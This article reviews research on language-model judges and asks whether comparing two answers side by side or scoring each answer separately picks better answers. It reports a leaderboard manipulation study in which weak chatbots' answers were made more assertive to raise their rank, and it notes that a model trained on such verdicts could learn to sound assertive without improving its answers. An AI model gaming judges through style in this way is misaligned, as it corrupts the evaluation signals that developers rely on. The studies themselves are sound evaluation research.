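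A second experiment measured accuracy directly. GPT-4 wrote answers to tasks that each had three formatting rules a program can check. Some answers followed all the rules and others broke one, two or three. The two larger judges mostly ranked the compliant answer higher, both when comparing and when scoring. When the faulty answer was more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring hardly changed. This is stronger evidence against comparison, because a judge that gave every answer the same mark would have failed the test.

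The researchers also tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking built from comparisons but much less in one built from scores. However, the score-based ranking was already inaccurate before the manipulation, since it placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six chatbots, in the bottom three.

### Choosing between equal answers

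On the formatting tasks, Tripathi and colleagues also paired compliant answers with restyled versions meant to follow the same rules. The correct verdict was a tie, which the comparison prompt allowed, but the judges chose it in only 2% to 7% of pairs. When they scored the answers separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs.

Not all of those pairs were equal. In one published example, the answer had to say whether the Arctic is cold for most of the year without using the words "yes" or "no". The original answer complies, but the assertive version uses "no" in the phrase "this is no place for the faint of heart", so a judge would have been right to prefer the original instead of declaring a tie.

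*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar pattern for pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. But both answers averaged above 9, so there may have been too little room at the top of the scale to show a real difference.

Some judges declare ties much more often than others. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, two judges compared the same pair of systems on 50 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 36 ties and Gemini 2.5 Flash declared 5.

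The harm from a false preference depends on how a developer uses the verdict. When a system must return one of two equally good answers, it does no harm if the judge prefers one for a bad reason. But a model trained on many such verdicts could learn to sound assertive instead of giving better answers.

### How reading side by side can mislead

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) use a job interview to explain the problem. An interviewer choosing a research engineer may prefer Alice to Bob because she speaks more fluently, although Bob may have stronger technical skills, which are harder to compare. Assessing each candidate alone keeps attention on the requirements of the job. But if Alice and Bob are equally fluent, seeing them together gives the interviewer useful context.

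The researchers tested this idea on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. One instruction asks for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine uses of AI. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth. For ordinary pairs, the researchers used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones. PREPAIR is the remedy the researchers propose.

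| Judge | Adversarial: scoring | Adversarial: comparing | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: comparing | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 54.23 | 51.55 | 60.65 | 61.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 78.06 | 61.72 | 67.20 | 64.10 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 80.88 | 54.64 | 67.90 | 65.34 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 86.21 | 52.29 | 69.41 | 69.50 |

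All four judges did worse at comparing than at scoring on the adversarial pairs, but better at comparing on the ordinary ones. The adversarial gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 1.9 points, or six of 319 pairs, for GPT-4o. Stronger judges may therefore do nearly as well at comparing as at scoring on adversarial pairs.

The advantage of comparison on the ordinary MT-Bench pairs is probably exaggerated. MT-Bench allows ties, and the researchers used whole-number scores there, which tie easily. That would explain why GPT-4o did worse at scoring than GPT-4o mini. On 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where ties were not an option and the scores were probability-weighted averages, comparison still did better than scoring, but its lead with GPT-4o was 3.6 points instead of 17.

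### Assessing each answer before comparing

To find out why comparison failed, Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. They then read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the bad answer's flaw and chosen that answer anyway.

PREPAIR separates the assessment from the choice:

1. The judge reads the instruction and answer A, and writes an assessment of A alone.
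2. In a separate call, it does the same for answer B.
3. It reads the instruction, both answers and both assessments, then picks the better answer.

In the example about artificial intelligence, the judge assessed the list separately, criticised it for going beyond the instruction, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

Across six judges, PREPAIR raised average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 59.5% to 70.6%. The paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative improvement, not a gain in percentage points. A control version that put the same two assessments inside a single comparison prompt reached only 62.6%, so most of the gain came from reading the answers separately. The paper lists Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at plain comparison as 48.59% in one table and 61.44% in another. If the higher figure is correct, comparing did no worse than scoring for this judge.

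GPT-4o barely benefited from PREPAIR. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points compared with plain comparison, though it still beat scoring. PREPAIR adds relatively little extra work when there are many candidates, because each assessment can be reused in every comparison involving that answer. Judging all pairs among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons but only 16 assessments.

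Clear criteria can also make comparison more accurate, even when the judge doesn't read each answer separately. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own criteria for each task before comparing the answers, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.05% to 53.92%, almost as high as with PREPAIR. Guan and Du also found that comparison worked once judges were told what to look for. The errors in comparison may therefore depend less on seeing two answers together than on lacking clear criteria.

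### Good scores overall, poor choices within each question

Scoring answers separately can also fail to identify the best one, and the usual checks can miss this. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would accept. Yet choosing the top-scoring answer captured only 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

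The overall correlation is misleading because it rewards a judge for telling easy questions from hard ones. In this invented example, each question has three answers:

| Question | Scores the answers deserve | Judge's scores | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A 95, B 90, C 85 | A 88, B 90, C 92 | C, the worst |
| Hard | D 45, E 40, F 35 | D 38, E 40, F 42 | F, the worst |

The judge correctly scores answers to the easy question higher than answers to the hard one, so its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the deserved scores. But within each question, it ranks the answers in reverse. Landesberg measures how well a judge can select among answers to the same question by subtracting each question's average from its scores before calculating the correlation. This within-prompt correlation is −1 in the example and was 0.27 for GPT-5.

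In the Arena data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts and 19% between answers to the same prompt. A judge could therefore correlate fairly well overall with the reference scores while having little ability to choose between answers.

Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5's scores tied in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but that isn't the main problem. In Landesberg's simulation, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels lowered the gain captured only slightly, from 57.6% to 54.9%. Breaking the ties isn't enough either. In a trial on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

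### What comparison recovered

GPT-5 could often tell which of two answers was better even when it gave them the same score. Of the 7,000 pairs Landesberg had GPT-5 judge in both formats, 3,662 had tied scores but different reference scores. When comparing the answers directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. This helps explain why, on the full set of pairs, comparison captured about three times as much of the possible gain as scoring.

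Comparison gave mixed results for choosing among four answers. On 3,741 prompts, it captured 51.3% of the possible gain using whatever comparisons were available, while scoring captured 20.7%. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. Comparison did worse than scoring in two smaller trials that ran all six. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparison captured 68.6% and scoring 79.8%. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, comparison captured 12.3% and scoring 26.2%.

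These trials are weak evidence against comparison. GPT-5's separate scores captured 79.8% of the gain in the small trial and 21.0% in the main test, so chance or some difference in set-up had a much larger effect than the choice between comparing and scoring. Using four comparisons per prompt also did slightly better than all six, which again suggests noise.

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the format. With scoring alone on the same 500 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 23.8% of the gain, Claude Sonnet 4 captured 47.7% and GPT-5.2 captured 69.4%.

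### Whether the studies conflict

The studies ask judges to do different things and count different outcomes as errors.

| Test | Answers in each pair | Ties when comparing | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues, flips | The loser has a new style | Allowed | Reversing the judge's first verdict |
| Tripathi and colleagues, equal answers | Only the style should differ | Allowed | Preferring either answer |
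| Jeong and colleagues, adversarial | One looks good but disobeys the instruction | Not allowed | Disagreeing with the human label |
| Landesberg | Unaltered | Only if indistinguishable | Choosing the answer with the lower reference score |

Whether scoring or comparing does better can depend entirely on how ties are treated. Suppose a judge scores answers separately, giving tied scores to 90% of equal pairs and 60% of unequal pairs, and picks the better answer in 75% of the remaining unequal pairs. When the same judge compares answers directly, it declares ties in 5% of equal pairs and no unequal pairs, and picks the better answer in 80% of the unequal pairs. These rates are close to those Tripathi and colleagues found for equal pairs and Landesberg found for unequal pairs.

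| Share of pairs that are equal | Correct verdicts, scoring | Correct verdicts, comparing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% |
| Half | 60% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 5% |

Scoring looks better once the two answers are equally good in more than 37% of pairs, although the judge's abilities haven't changed. But a system that has to return one answer loses nothing by picking either of two equally good ones. When one answer is better, scoring with random tie-breaking returns it 60% of the time, and comparison returns it 80% of the time. So comparison selects answers better in this example, unless misleading style lowers its accuracy on these pairs below 60%.

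The disagreement is therefore about pairs in which the worse answer looks better. These are probably less common when one model wrote all the candidates, because its attempts tend to share a style, which favours comparison by Jeong's reasoning. Answers from different models vary more in tone and length. But even one model's attempts can differ in ways that mislead the judge. V1-Infer, for example, chose an elaborate patch that failed instead of a short one that worked.

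### Evidence from 2026

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested both formats on 454 pairs of replies to hateful messages. They used 12 open-weight models, including the two large judges from Tripathi and colleagues' study, and allowed ties. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found neither format significantly better overall.

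Qwen2.5-72B reached a kappa of 0.35 on whether a reply makes a coherent argument when the researchers derived its verdicts from separate scores, and 0.25 when it compared replies directly. Llama-3.3-70B did better with comparison when the prompt had no examples (0.18 to 0.00) and better with scoring when it had them (0.26 to 0.17). The reference verdicts may favour scoring, because they come from experts' separate marks and about half of them are ties.

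Comparing answers made the judges agree more with each other than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B, for example, had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. This could be because the judges favor the same surface features, or because they disagree with the experts for the same good reasons.

That possibility affects how to read *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), which compared formats for ranking whole AI systems. The paper estimated how reliable one judge's ranking would be with unlimited questions, where 1 means that judges have no individual preferences for particular systems. The estimate was 0.99 for comparison and 0.60 to 0.80 for scoring, but most of the scoring figures come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. Six current judges reached 0.80 to 0.93 when scoring on the same sets of questions, so the advantage of comparison is smaller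 than it first appears. The estimate also measures agreement among judges, not accuracy. When the order was not swapped, a system gained 8.6 percentage points by appearing first.

Comparing and scoring can also agree about which system is better. In *RARE* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compared scripts from two training methods on 596 queries, and both favoured the method that had scored higher when the two were scored separately. Human majorities also preferred that method in 38 of 60 pairs and the other in 13. Errors on individual answers can average out over hundreds of queries, so this agreement is weak evidence about choosing one answer to one question.

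None of these three studies repeats the style rewrites with a current frontier judge. Older results may not apply to one, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and that bias towards long answers varied by model family.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would give one judge the same candidates, criteria and token budget, and change only whether it saw the answers one at a time or in pairs. Programming problems with hidden tests would suit this experiment because the tests determine which answers are correct. Each program would come with its original explanation, a neutral paraphrase or an assertive rewrite, while the code stayed the same. The neutral paraphrase would separate the effect of assertive style from the effect of rewriting.

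The candidates should be a model's ordinary attempts, not pairs built to be equal or deceptive. The judge would see each pair in both orders. Both formats would use the judge's probabilities instead of whole-number scores or simple verdicts on which candidate is better, and break any remaining ties at random. Because comparison prompts are longer, scoring would get extra calls until the token counts matched. The test would measure how often the chosen program passed the tests.

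The experiment would also have to be much larger than the existing trials. If the choice of format changed the chosen program's pass/fail result on a fifth of the problems, the experiment would need about 1,700 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Landesberg's trial of all six comparisons with GPT-5 had 40 prompts.
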